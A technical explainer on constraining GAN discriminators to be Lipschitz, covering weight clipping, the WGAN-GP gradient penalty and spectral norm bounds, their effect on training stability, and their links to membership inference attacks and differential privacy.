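# Lipschitz constraints on GAN discriminators: weight clipping, gradient penalties and spectral normalisation, and their effects on training stability and privacy leakage

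## GANs, the Lipschitz condition and privacy leakage

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of examples, usually images, and produces new ones that resemble them. It has two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator scores real and generated samples by how likely each is to be real. The two networks train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real samples from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce samples that score higher. GANs were introduced in 2014. Many text-to-image systems now use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step (Shirvani, *Image Generation Models*, 2026), whereas a GAN produces an image in a single pass through the generator.

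GAN training often fails, commonly because the discriminator's output changes too sharply with its input. The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply the output can change. Weight clipping, gradient penalties and spectral normalisation are all ways to limit this constant, mainly to make training stable. The limit might also make it harder for the discriminator to single out individual training examples, which would be important if those examples were medical scans or photographs of faces.

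### The game and its loss

Write $p_r$ for the distribution of real data, $z$ for the random input, $G(z)$ for a generated sample and $D(x)$ for the discriminator's score, a number between 0 and 1. The original objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The discriminator increases this quantity by scoring real samples near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator decreases it by moving its samples to where $D$ is high. Training alternates between the two, typically taking one or more gradient steps for the discriminator and then one for the generator.

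The generator never receives a real image. By the chain rule, its gradient is $\nabla_x D$, the slope of the discriminator $D$ at a generated sample, multiplied by a term for how that sample moves when the generator's weights change. This slope is therefore the generator's only training signal. The generator learns nothing if the slope is zero, and its weights change abruptly if the slope is very large.

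For a fixed generator with distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_r(x)/(p_r(x)+p_g(x))$. Substituting it into the objective gives $2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_r,p_g) - 2\log 2$. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(p/m)$ over samples from $p$. In theory, one trains the discriminator to its optimum, takes a generator step that reduces the JS divergence, and repeats, but this goes wrong in practice.

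### How training fails

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that the generator's gradient under the original loss shrinks to zero as the discriminator approaches one that separates real and generated images perfectly. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image of several thousand pixels can only reach a thin, low-dimensional sheet within the space of all images. Real images also seem to lie on a thin sheet. Two such sheets almost never line up, so a perfect discriminator exists that scores 1 on real images and 0 on generated ones, and its slope is zero on nearly all of both sheets.

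Their experiment supports this. They trained a standard convolutional GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the 25-pass generator, whose samples already looked good. In one case the generator's gradient fell by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator iterations.

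Practitioners had long worked around this by having the generator minimise $-\log D(G(z))$ instead, which gives a strong gradient when the discriminator is confident. But Arjovsky and Bottou showed that if the discriminator differs from the perfect one by random noise, the generator's updates under this loss have infinite variance. They concede that this noise assumption is too strong, but in the same frozen-generator experiment the gradients did grow rapidly and become noisier.

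The gradient can also explode in a second way. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) examines the optimal discriminator's raw score, before it is squashed to between 0 and 1. That score is $\log p_r(x) - \log p_g(x)$, and its gradient is $\nabla p_r/p_r - \nabla p_g/p_g$. The gradient can be arbitrarily large wherever either density is close to zero, and nothing in the original objective discourages this.

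The other familiar failure is mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow part of the data's variety, such as one kind of bedroom from a dataset of thousands. If the discriminator is fixed, the generator minimises its loss by putting all its output on the few points with the highest scores. The $-\log D$ loss makes collapse worse. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that its gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\|p_r) - 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_g,p_r)$, and this form of KL penalises unrealistic samples heavily but barely penalises leaving out part of the data.

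### The Lipschitz constant

A function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$,

$$|f(u)-f(v)| \le K\,\|u-v\|.$$

The smallest $K$ that satisfies the condition is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. Changes are measured by Euclidean distance, which for images is the distance between their lists of pixel values.

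For a differentiable function on a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the gradient, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. If the gradient norm never exceeds $K$, the output changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance along the straight line from $v$ to $u$, so by at most $K\|u-v\|$ in total. Convexity ensures that this line stays inside the domain. The constant also cannot be smaller than the gradient norm at any point $x$, because the output changes at a rate of $\|\nabla f(x)\|$ over a tiny step along the gradient. Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0,x)$, which is not differentiable at zero. However, a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, and the rule still holds, as Scaman and Virmaux (2018) note in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*.

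A cap $K$ on this constant rules out a perfect discriminator when real and generated samples are close enough. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the closest real and generated samples. A discriminator that scores 1 on the real sample and 0 on the generated one changes by 1 over a distance $\delta$, so its Lipschitz constant is at least $1/\delta$. As the generator improves, $\delta$ shrinks and this lower bound grows without limit. Perfect separation becomes impossible once $\delta$ drops below $1/K$.

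A discriminator can be Lipschitz in its input, with the weights held fixed, or Lipschitz in its weights, with the input held fixed. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, use both assumptions and warn that they are separate. "Lipschitz constant" without qualification means the constant with respect to the input.

### Two parallel lines

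Capping the discriminator would be an ad hoc fix if the original loss were otherwise sound. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, argued that it is not, and that the trouble lies in the JS divergence. Their alternative is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(p,q) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|,$$

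where $\gamma$ ranges over all transport plans, that is, all ways of pairing the mass of $p$ with the mass of $q$.

In their example, the real data lie uniformly on a vertical segment of length 1 at horizontal position 0. The generator has a single parameter $\theta$ and produces points uniformly on an identical segment at horizontal position $\theta$. Training should bring $\theta$ to 0.

Every bit of mass has to move at least $|\theta|$ sideways, and sliding each point straight across costs exactly that. So $W = |\theta|$.

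For the JS divergence, take $\theta \neq 0$. The mixture $m$ has half its mass on each line, so the real density is twice the density of $m$ everywhere on the line of real data, which makes $\mathrm{KL}(p\|m) = \log 2$. The KL divergence for the other line is also $\log 2$, and the JS divergence is the average of the two, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. It has this value for every $\theta \neq 0$ and drops to 0 only when the lines coincide. Its slope with respect to $\theta$ is therefore zero whenever the lines are apart, so gradient descent cannot use it to bring them together. The Wasserstein distance, $|\theta|$, has slope $+1$ or $-1$ whenever the lines are apart, so gradient descent moves $\theta$ towards 0.

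The example is artificial, but Arjovsky and Bottou had already proved that the JS divergence equals $\log 2$ for any two distributions on low-dimensional manifolds that do not align, however close the manifolds are.

### Why the critic has to be 1-Lipschitz

Nobody can search over all transport plans between two distributions of images. A classical theorem, Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, replaces that search with another:

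$$W(p_r,p_g) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \big(\mathbb{E}_{p_r} f - \mathbb{E}_{p_g} f\big).$$

Here $\|f\|_L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$, and $\mathbb{E}_{p} f$ is the average value of $f$ over samples from $p$. The formula replaces the search for an optimal transport plan with a search for the function that gives real data the highest average score relative to generated data, among functions whose slope never exceeds 1. A neural network can serve as $f$. The literature calls this network a critic because it outputs an unbounded number instead of a probability.

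For any transport plan and any 1-Lipschitz $f$, the difference in average scores equals the average of $f(x)-f(y)$ over the pairs in the plan. Each of those terms is at most $\|x-y\|$, so the difference cannot exceed the plan's transport cost. The harder part of the theorem is that the best $f$ makes the difference equal to the minimum transport cost.

The two lines show why the critic's slope needs a cap. With $\theta > 0$, the critic $f(x,y) = -x$ scores real points 0 and generated points $-\theta$, so the gap is $\theta$, exactly the Wasserstein distance. The critic $-10x$ would give a gap of $10\theta$, and $-1000x$ would give $1000\theta$. Without a cap on the slope, the gap has no maximum and can't measure the distance. With a cap of $K$ instead of 1, the maximum is $K \cdot W$, which is still usable because a constant factor only rescales the generator's gradient. The exact value of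 $K$ matters less than keeping it finite and constant.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a standard discriminator and a critic to optimality on two separate Gaussian distributions. The discriminator saturated and gave almost no gradient, while the critic became nearly linear, with a usable gradient everywhere. They also argued that training the critic to optimality at every step makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse happens when a generator exploits a fixed discriminator. This argument assumes that the critic reaches the best of all 1-Lipschitz functions, which they describe as a pretty strong assumption. A real critic can only reach the best function that its architecture and constraint allow.

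### A bound for a whole network

How does one cap the Lipschitz constant of a deep network? The usual answer goes layer by layer. If $f$ changes by at most $a$ per unit of input and $g$ by at most $b$ per unit of its own input, then $g$ applied after $f$ changes by at most $ab$. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$, the constant is the spectral norm $\sigma(W)$, the most the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. A discriminator with weight matrices $W^1,\dots,W^{L+1}$ and ReLU between them therefore satisfies

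$$\|f\|_L \le \prod_{l=1}^{L+1} \sigma(W^l).$$

The bound applies to the discriminator's raw score. A standard discriminator then uses the sigmoid function to turn the score into a probability. This step lowers the overall bound because the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is ¼, a value Luo and colleagues give in correcting earlier papers that put it at 1.

The product of the layers' spectral norms, which bounds the discriminator's Lipschitz constant, is sensitive to small changes in each layer. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 each allow a Lipschitz constant of up to 1,024, while ten layers at ½ limit it to less than 0.001. Weight clipping limits the spectral norms by confining every matrix entry to a small interval, and spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its spectral norm. Gradient penalties constrain the gradient norm directly at sampled points, without using the product.

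The product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it is often loose. It is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most, after passing through the ReLU, lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens. In an idealised case with random directions and one dominant direction per layer, Scaman and Virmaux calculated that each activation loosens the bound by a factor of about $\pi$. With five weight layers and four activations between them, the true constant would then be at most about a hundredth of the product. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so there is no known efficient way to check how loose the bound is. A discriminator guaranteed to have a constant of at most 1 may therefore have one far below 1.

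### Who holds the training data

Only the discriminator takes training records as input. Information about a record passes into the discriminator's weights, then into its slope at generated samples, and then into the generator's weights. After training, developers usually discard the discriminator because they need only the generator, but the generator can still retain information about individual records. For example, if the discriminator has a sharp peak at a particular face, its slope nearby pulls generated samples towards that face.

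Memorisation is a network's encoding of particular training examples. A discriminator that has memorised examples scores them higher than comparable unseen ones, and a generator that has done so produces near-copies of them. The GAN objective does little to prevent this. Arora and colleagues consider a generator that only reproduces its training set. The Wasserstein distance between its output and the training data is about 0 when measured on finite samples, but its distance from the true distribution, a high-dimensional Gaussian in their example, is more than 1. No realistic number of samples closes this gap. If the critic is limited in size, the distance it measures on the sample is close to the one it would measure on the whole distribution, provided the training examples sufficiently outnumber its parameters. However, such a critic can give a distance near zero for two distributions that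 are far apart.

The generalisation gap, the difference between the discriminator's loss on its training data and its loss on unseen data from the same source, measures the discriminator's contribution to privacy leakage. (Arora and colleagues use "generalisation" for a related quantity, the difference between the distance measured on samples and the distance between the full distributions.) A Lipschitz constraint can limit this gap because a $K$-Lipschitz discriminator's scores for a training image and an unseen one differ by at most $K$ times the distance between them. This limit is weak when images are far apart in pixel space, as they usually are. *Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) connects Lipschitz constraints to privacy leakage by treating the constraints as a matter of generalisation and measuring leakage with attacks on the trained model.

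### Membership inference

Those attacks are membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. Membership can be sensitive by itself. If a hospital trains a GAN on scans of patients with one disease, knowing that a patient's scan was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *LOGAN*, published the first membership inference attacks on generative models. In the basic version, the attacker has a copy of the discriminator and a pool of candidate records, and knows that $n$ of the records were in the training set. The attacker scores every record with the discriminator and names the $n$ highest-scoring ones as members. The attack works to the extent that the discriminator has overfitted, and it worked very well on some GANs. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*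 (2023) identifies the generalisation gap as the main intuition behind the attack.

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's parameters and black-box if they can only query it. Hayes and colleagues' black-box attacker, who lacks the discriminator, trains a new GAN on samples from the target generator and uses its discriminator instead. The terms are slightly ambiguous for GANs, which have two networks, so *GAN-Leaks* (2019) asks separately whether the attacker can access the discriminator, the generator, and the random input behind each sample. It considers access to the discriminator rare, arising only when developers publish the entire model for others to fine-tune. Hayes and colleagues also considered access through data breaches. In either case, an attack on the discriminator shows what the model retained from its training data, which can be much more than an attacker could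 learn from the released generator.

Two numbers summarise an attack's success. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The TPR at low FPR is the share of members the attack identifies when its threshold is strict enough to wrongly flag very few non-members, say one in a thousand. An attack can seriously harm a few people even when its AUC is close to 0.5. For example, an attack that identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC of 0.505. It fully reveals the membership of that 1%, and its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is about 1.1%, eleven times what guessing would achieve. The generalisation gap is also an average, so it can miss the harm to these people.

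### Differential privacy

A failed attack shows only that this attack failed. Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee against all of them, and it belongs to the training algorithm, not to any one trained model. An algorithm $M$ with some randomness in it satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP if, for any two datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(A)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(B)\in S] + \delta.$$

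With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, differential privacy ensures that the trained weights would have been almost as likely if any one person's record had been left out. The true positive rate of any membership attack is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most about 0.27% of members, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the multiplier is about 22,000, so at the same false positive rate the bound exceeds 100% and does not limit the attack.

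DP also survives further processing, so if the discriminator trains under DP and the generator learns only through it, the generator has the same guarantee. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier work that generated synthetic clinical-trial participants this way, adding noise to the discriminator's gradients. The noise has to be scaled to the sensitivity of those gradients, which is the most that one record can change them.

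A Lipschitz cap on the discriminator does not by itself give a differential privacy (DP) guarantee. For fixed weights, the cap limits how much the score changes when the input changes, while DP concerns how much the weights change when the dataset changes.

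## Weight clipping

The simplest way to limit a critic's slope is to limit the size of its weights. After each update, weight clipping resets any weight above $c$ to $c$ and any weight below $-c$ to $-c$, where $c$ is a small positive number. Arjovsky and colleagues used it in 2017 to train the first Wasserstein GAN (WGAN). The faults of clipping prompted the development of the gradient penalty.

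### The WGAN algorithm

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw 64 real images and 64 random inputs, and turn the random inputs into images with the generator.
2. Compute the critic's average score on the real images minus its average score on the generated ones, and find the gradient of this gap with respect to the critic's weights.
3. Move the weights a small step in the direction that widens the gap, with a learning rate of 0.00005.
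4. Clip every weight to $[-0.01, 0.01]$.
5. After five rounds of steps 1 to 4, draw 64 new random inputs and update the generator once, to raise the critic's average score on generated images.

The critic takes five training steps for each generator step because the gap between its average scores on real and generated samples estimates the Wasserstein distance only if the critic is close to the best one available.

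The optimiser is RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Arjovsky and colleagues found that Adam, which also averages past gradients (momentum), sometimes made training unstable. When the loss blew up, Adam's step usually pointed against the current gradient. They suspected momentum, since the critic's task changes whenever the generator does and old gradients become outdated.

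The WGAN experiments used 64 by 64 pixel photographs of bedrooms, a convolutional critic and three generators. WGAN produced recognisable samples with all three. A standard GAN did as well with the usual convolutional generator, but it failed to learn with a stripped-down version and suffered mode collapse with a fully connected one. The WGAN critic's loss also fell as the samples improved, so developers could use it to track progress. The researchers compared the samples by eye.

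### From bounded weights to a bounded slope

Clipping confines the weights to a closed, bounded box. The network's Lipschitz constant is bounded over this box, so every critic that clipping allows is $K$-Lipschitz for the same $K$.

For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, one can find the limit directly. Each output is a sum of $n$ terms with weights no larger than $c$, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality it is at most $c\sqrt{n}\,\|x\|$. Combining $m$ such outputs gives

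$$\sigma(W) \le c\sqrt{mn}.$$

Multiplying these limits across the layers bounds the whole critic.

Weight clipping rarely gives a Lipschitz bound close to 1. For example, a fully connected critic for 64 by 64 colour images takes 12,288 pixel values as input. If it has four hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and its weights are clipped at 0.01, the spectral norm is at most about 25 for the first matrix, 5.12 for each of the three matrices between hidden layers and 0.23 for the last. These limits multiply to about 760. Doubling the width to 1,024 raises the product to about 12,200 with the same clipping value. *A Wasserstein perspective of Vanilla GANs* (2024) describes a small experiment that clipped an ordinary GAN's weights at 0.5. Given the network's width and depth, the Lipschitz constant remained far above the value that Wasserstein GANs use in theory.

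These figures cover the whole family of clipped critics. The critic that training produces can have a much lower Lipschitz constant, which no efficient method computes exactly. The gap between the critic's average scores for real and generated samples therefore estimates the Wasserstein distance multiplied by an unknown factor. This does little harm to the generator's training, because RMSProp normalises the gradient and so cancels any constant factor. However, Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the factor depends on the critic's architecture, which makes losses from different critics hard to compare.

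### Twelve layers of clipped weights

How much a clipped layer can stretch its input depends heavily on the signs of its weights. Suppose every weight in a 512 by 512 layer is either 0.01 or −0.01. If all the weights are positive, an input vector of length 1 with 512 equal entries makes each output $512 \times 0.01/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.226$, so the output vector has length 5.12, the largest value the bound allows. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the spectral norm is only about $2 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{512} \approx 0.45$.

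The difference compounds with depth. This is the product of the spectral norms over 12 such layers, for three values of $c$:

| Clipping limit $c$ | All weights at $+c$ | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $3 \times 10^{20}$ | $7 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 0.01 | $3 \times 10^{8}$ | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.001 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $7 \times 10^{-17}$ |

A clipping limit of $c = 0.01$ allows both a critic that multiplies signals by 300 million and one that shrinks them to less than a ten-thousandth of their size. The values in the first column are attainable because the signals stay positive and ReLU passes them unchanged. The values in the second column are upper bounds, since they describe the signal that each layer stretches most. At $c = 0.01$, an ordinary signal shrinks to about 0.16 of its length per layer, or about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ over twelve layers.

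Gradients pass backwards through the same matrices, so they grow or shrink in the same way. The generator's gradient passes through the entire critic, so it is scaled by the full factor. RMSProp's rescaling compensates for moderate shrinkage, but it adds a small constant, typically $10^{-8}$, to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so gradients far below that constant barely change the weights.

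Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues observed both failures in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). They trained WGANs on the Swiss Roll, a toy dataset of points along a spiral, using 12-layer ReLU networks for the generator and the critic. They measured the gradient of the critic's loss at each layer with $c$ set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and in every case it grew or decayed exponentially from the output back towards the input. A value between these might work, but a developer would have to search for it again whenever the width or depth changed.

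These networks had no batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output using its mean and standard deviation across a batch of examples. Arjovsky and colleagues had relied on it, and Gulrajani and colleagues agree that it helps somewhat, though very deep clipped critics often failed to converge even with it. Batch normalisation also weakens the Lipschitz guarantee, because dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies a signal, and the bound from the clipped matrices alone doesn't account for this. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes the same problem for layer normalisation, a related technique that is not Lipschitz when the standard deviation can approach zero.

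### What a clipped critic learns

A clipped critic also tends to learn functions that are too simple. Doubling the weights of its last layer doubles the gap between real and generated scores, so training pushes weights away from zero until they reach the clipping limit. Gulrajani and colleagues plotted the weights of a trained critic and found them concentrated at the two ends of the allowed interval.

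A proof in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains why this matters. The best $K$-Lipschitz critic has to use its full slope $K$ somewhere, since otherwise one could scale it up and widen the gap. The proof identifies which clipped ReLU critics reach the largest slope that clipping allows. In the first layer, all the weights attached to a given input must equal $c$, or all must equal $-c$. Every weight in the later layers must equal $c$. All the units in a layer then compute the same number, and, leaving out the constant terms (biases) in each layer, the whole network reduces to

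$$f(x) = a\,\max(0,\; s\cdot x),$$

where $a$ is a constant and $s$ is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s, one per input value. This function is a ramp, flat on one side of a plane and rising steadily on the other. The best critic for a real dataset is almost never a single ramp, so the clipped family almost never contains the best critic for its own $K$.

A clipped critic can represent more complicated functions only with gentler slopes. In a critic with one input and one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units, each unit can bend the function once, changing its slope by at most $c^2$. If all the units bend at the same place and in the same direction, they make a ramp with slope $nc^2$. A tent shape has a slope of at most $nc^2/2$ on each side, because the bend at the top has to reverse the slope. A zigzag with ten bends has a slope of at most $nc^2/20$. Training favours functions that produce a larger gap,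 so it can select a steep, crude critic over a shallow, accurate one.

Gulrajani and colleagues call this capacity underuse. They demonstrated it on several toy distributions by fixing the "generator" to output real data plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, then training clipped critics to optimality without batch normalisation. The noise leaves the mean unchanged, so the two distributions differ only in their higher moments, which describe spread and shape. The clipped critics failed to capture higher moments of the data and learned very simple approximations of the best function. Critics trained with a gradient penalty followed the data's structure much more closely.

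This evidence consists of plots of the critic's scores on toy data. Gulrajani and colleagues do not claim that each fault always occurs in practice, and the bedroom experiments show that a clipped critic can train a good image generator. Gulrajani and colleagues also found similar problems when, instead of clipping individual weights, they limited the norm of the weights, used weight normalisation, or penalised large weights.

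### Why its inventors used it

Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" in the paper that introduced it. They wrote that a large $c$ slows the critic's training because its weights take a long time to reach their limits. RMSProp moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step when the gradient is steady, so a weight starting at zero needs about 200 critic steps (40 generator updates) to reach 0.01 and about 20,000 critic steps to reach 1. Until the weights settle, the critic is further from optimal and the scale of its slope keeps changing. They also warned that a small $c$ can make gradients vanish in networks with many layers or without batch normalisation.

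*Wasserstein GAN* tested a few alternatives to weight clipping, including projecting the weights onto a sphere, and found little difference. The paper kept clipping because it was simple and already performed well, and encouraged other researchers to improve on the method.

### What clipping still offers

Clipping adds almost no computation, because it only compares each weight with the upper and lower limits after each update and needs no extra pass through the network. Luo and colleagues list this efficiency as clipping's advantage and the loss of capacity as its main drawback.

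Weight clipping can also interfere with pretrained networks, which developers often use as a starting point. Forcing pretrained weights into a narrow interval would overwrite much of what they encode. *Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026) describes a GAN that generates images of bacterial colonies from DNA sequences, with a pretrained image network inside its critic. The GAN uses a gradient penalty partly to keep clipping from interfering with that network.

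The stronger argument for weight clipping is that it bounds the critic's slope at every input. A gradient penalty only discourages steep slopes at the points sampled during training, so the critic may be steeper elsewhere. Some private training methods rely on the bound from weight clipping to limit how much one record can change a gradient.

Li, Zaheer and colleagues (2018) wanted the bound for a different reason in *Point Cloud GAN*. Their system generates 3D objects as sets of surface points. It estimates the Wasserstein distance between real and generated points from above, by matching the points directly, and from below, with a critic. If the critic is $K$-Lipschitz, its gap divided by $K$ cannot exceed the true distance, so a valid lower estimate requires a known $K$. Softer constraints had worked better than clipping in earlier research, but they did not guarantee any $K$.

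Li and colleagues combined clipping with a softer constraint that limits the critic's average squared output. Because the softer constraint does most to restrain the critic, $c$ can be large without the numerical trouble that a large $c$ causes when clipping is used alone. The guarantee is very loose, however, because $K$ grows with $c$ at every layer. Dividing by such a large $K$ gives a valid lower bound that is close to zero.

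On ModelNet40, a benchmark of 3D objects in 40 categories, combining the upper and lower estimates gave an average distance of 48.4 between generated points and the true surface, compared with 79.6 for the critic alone and 52.4 for direct matching alone (lower is better). The combination also covered slightly more of the surface than either alone. These results support using the two estimates together, but they do not isolate the effect of clipping, because every version with a critic used it.

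More recent work puts the hard limit on the spectral norm of each weight matrix instead of on individual weights. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares seven ways of constraining weights in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The best three were spectral normalisation and two methods that cap a matrix's singular values, one softly and one sharply. A limit on the spectral norm constrains the two 512 by 512 matrices above according to how much they can stretch a signal, 5.12 or 0.45 times, whereas clipping at 0.01 leaves both unchanged.

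## The gradient penalty of WGAN-GP

Weight clipping limits the critic's slope indirectly, by limiting the size of its weights. Gulrajani and colleagues documented the faults of clipping and proposed WGAN-GP (GP stands for gradient penalty), which measures the slope at sampled points and adds a term to the critic's loss that grows as the slope moves away from 1. Researchers still use the method widely, often with the settings published in 2017.

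### Why the target is 1

The target comes from a property of the best critic. Let $f^*$ be the best 1-Lipschitz critic for some pair of real and generated distributions, and take a cheapest transport plan between them, which pairs real points $x$ with generated points $y$. By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, the average of $f^*(x)-f^*(y)$ over these pairs equals the average of $\|x-y\|$. No single difference can exceed its distance, because $f^*$ is 1-Lipschitz. The two averages can therefore only agree if, for essentially every pair,

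$$f^*(x)-f^*(y)=\|x-y\|.$$

Now move along the straight line from $y$ to $x$. The critic's score has to rise by the full length of the line, and it can never rise faster than 1 per unit of distance. If it rose more slowly anywhere, it could not make up the difference later. So it rises at exactly 1 per unit all the way, and the component of its gradient along the line is 1. The whole gradient has norm at most 1, which leaves nothing for any sideways component. At every point on the line where $f^*$ is differentiable,

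$$\nabla f^* = \frac{x-y}{\|x-y\|},$$

which has norm 1. In the example of the two parallel lines, the best critic scores each point by minus its horizontal position, and its slope is indeed 1 along the horizontal segments that join matched points.

Gulrajani and colleagues turned this property into a loss. The critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]-\mathbb{E}_{p_r}[D(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big],$$

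where $\hat x$ is a random point on a line between a real and a generated sample, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They used $\lambda=10$ in every experiment, from toy problems to large image networks.

### The algorithm

One critic step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of real images $x$, generate a batch of images $\tilde x$, and draw a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each pair.
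2. Blend each pair pixel by pixel: $\hat x=\epsilon x+(1-\epsilon)\tilde x$.
3. Run the critic on $\hat x$ and backpropagate from its score to the pixels, which gives $\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)$.
4. Compute the loss above, differentiate it with respect to the critic's weights, and update them with Adam.

The generator takes one step after every five critic steps. By default, Adam runs with a learning rate of 0.0001 and without momentum, although the bedroom experiments described below used momentum.

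Step 4 differentiates a quantity that already contains a derivative. With a linear critic $D(x)=w\cdot x$, the slope is $w$ everywhere and the penalty is $\lambda(\|w\|-1)^2$. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $2\lambda(\|w\|-1)\,w/\|w\|$, so the update moves the length of $w$ towards 1. In a deep critic the slope is a product of weight matrices and the derivatives of the activation functions, so step 4 also involves the activations' second derivatives. ReLU's second derivative is zero except at the kink, where it does not exist, and this caused no trouble in practice. But Gulrajani and colleagues could not train networks with the ELU activation, whose first derivative is continuous but has a corner. Replacing ELU with a very similar function whose first derivative has no corner fixed the problem.

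The gradient penalty is incompatible with batch normalisation in the critic. The penalty constrains the gradient of each image's score with respect to that image alone, but batch normalisation uses statistics from the whole batch, so the score also depends on the other images. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore removed batch normalisation from the critic and suggested layer normalisation instead, which uses only each image's own features.

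### The 2017 experiments

Gulrajani and colleagues' main claim in 2017 was that WGAN-GP could train networks on which other methods failed. To test this, they listed options for both the generator and the discriminator: four activation functions, four depths from 4 to 20 layers, three widths, and normalisation on or off. They drew 200 combinations at random and trained each on 32 by 32 pixel images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, once with WGAN-GP and once with the standard GAN loss. They counted a run as successful if its Inception Score passed a threshold. This score, computed with an image classifier, is higher when each generated image clearly belongs to some class and the images together cover many classes.

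| Minimum Inception Score | Only standard GAN succeeded | Only WGAN-GP succeeded | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 88 | 110 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 147 | 42 | 11 |
| 7 | 1 | 104 | 5 | 90 |

Their ordinary convolutional GAN scored 7.24, so a threshold of 7 is close to the quality of a well-tuned network of the time. WGAN-GP passed it with 109 of the 200 architectures and the standard GAN with 6. The two sets of runs also differed in their loss, optimiser settings and type of critic normalisation, so the result does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The researchers warned that they had designed the set to show where their method works, so it is not a fair sample of all architectures.

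A second experiment used bedroom photographs to train a standard convolutional GAN and six harder variants, including one with a fully connected generator, one with no normalisation in either network, and one in which both networks were 101-layer residual networks, where each block adds its output to its input. The experiment trained each design for 200,000 iterations with each of four methods: WGAN-GP, weight clipping, the standard convolutional GAN recipe and least-squares GAN, which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error. Only WGAN-GP trained all seven designs with a single set of settings. The other three methods each became unstable or suffered mode collapse on some designs. The evidence for these results is visual inspection of a page of samples.

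On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, a residual network trained with WGAN-GP reached an Inception Score of 7.86 without using the class labels, beating the previous best published score of 7.72. With labels it scored 8.42, behind one competitor at 8.59. The improvement came from being able to train a better architecture. When the architectures were the same, WGAN-GP's samples were about as good as those of the standard loss, and a convolutional GAN reached its score sooner in wall-clock time. WGAN-GP also learned faster and scored higher than weight clipping when both used RMSProp.

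These scores are now only of historical interest. Stable runs also do not prove that the method converges, and later analysis found simple cases where it does not.

### What the penalty enforces, and where

The penalty does not cap the slope at 1. Suppose the critic for the two parallel lines, a distance $\theta$ apart, has slope $g$ in the horizontal direction. The gap between its real and generated scores is $g\theta$, so it maximises $g\theta-\lambda(g-1)^2$, and the best choice is

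$$g = 1+\frac{\theta}{2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=10$, the critic's slope is 1.05 when the lines are 1 apart and 2 when they are 20 apart. The slope rises above 1 whenever this widens the gap between the critic's outputs on the two lines by more than it raises the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the excess but does not remove it.

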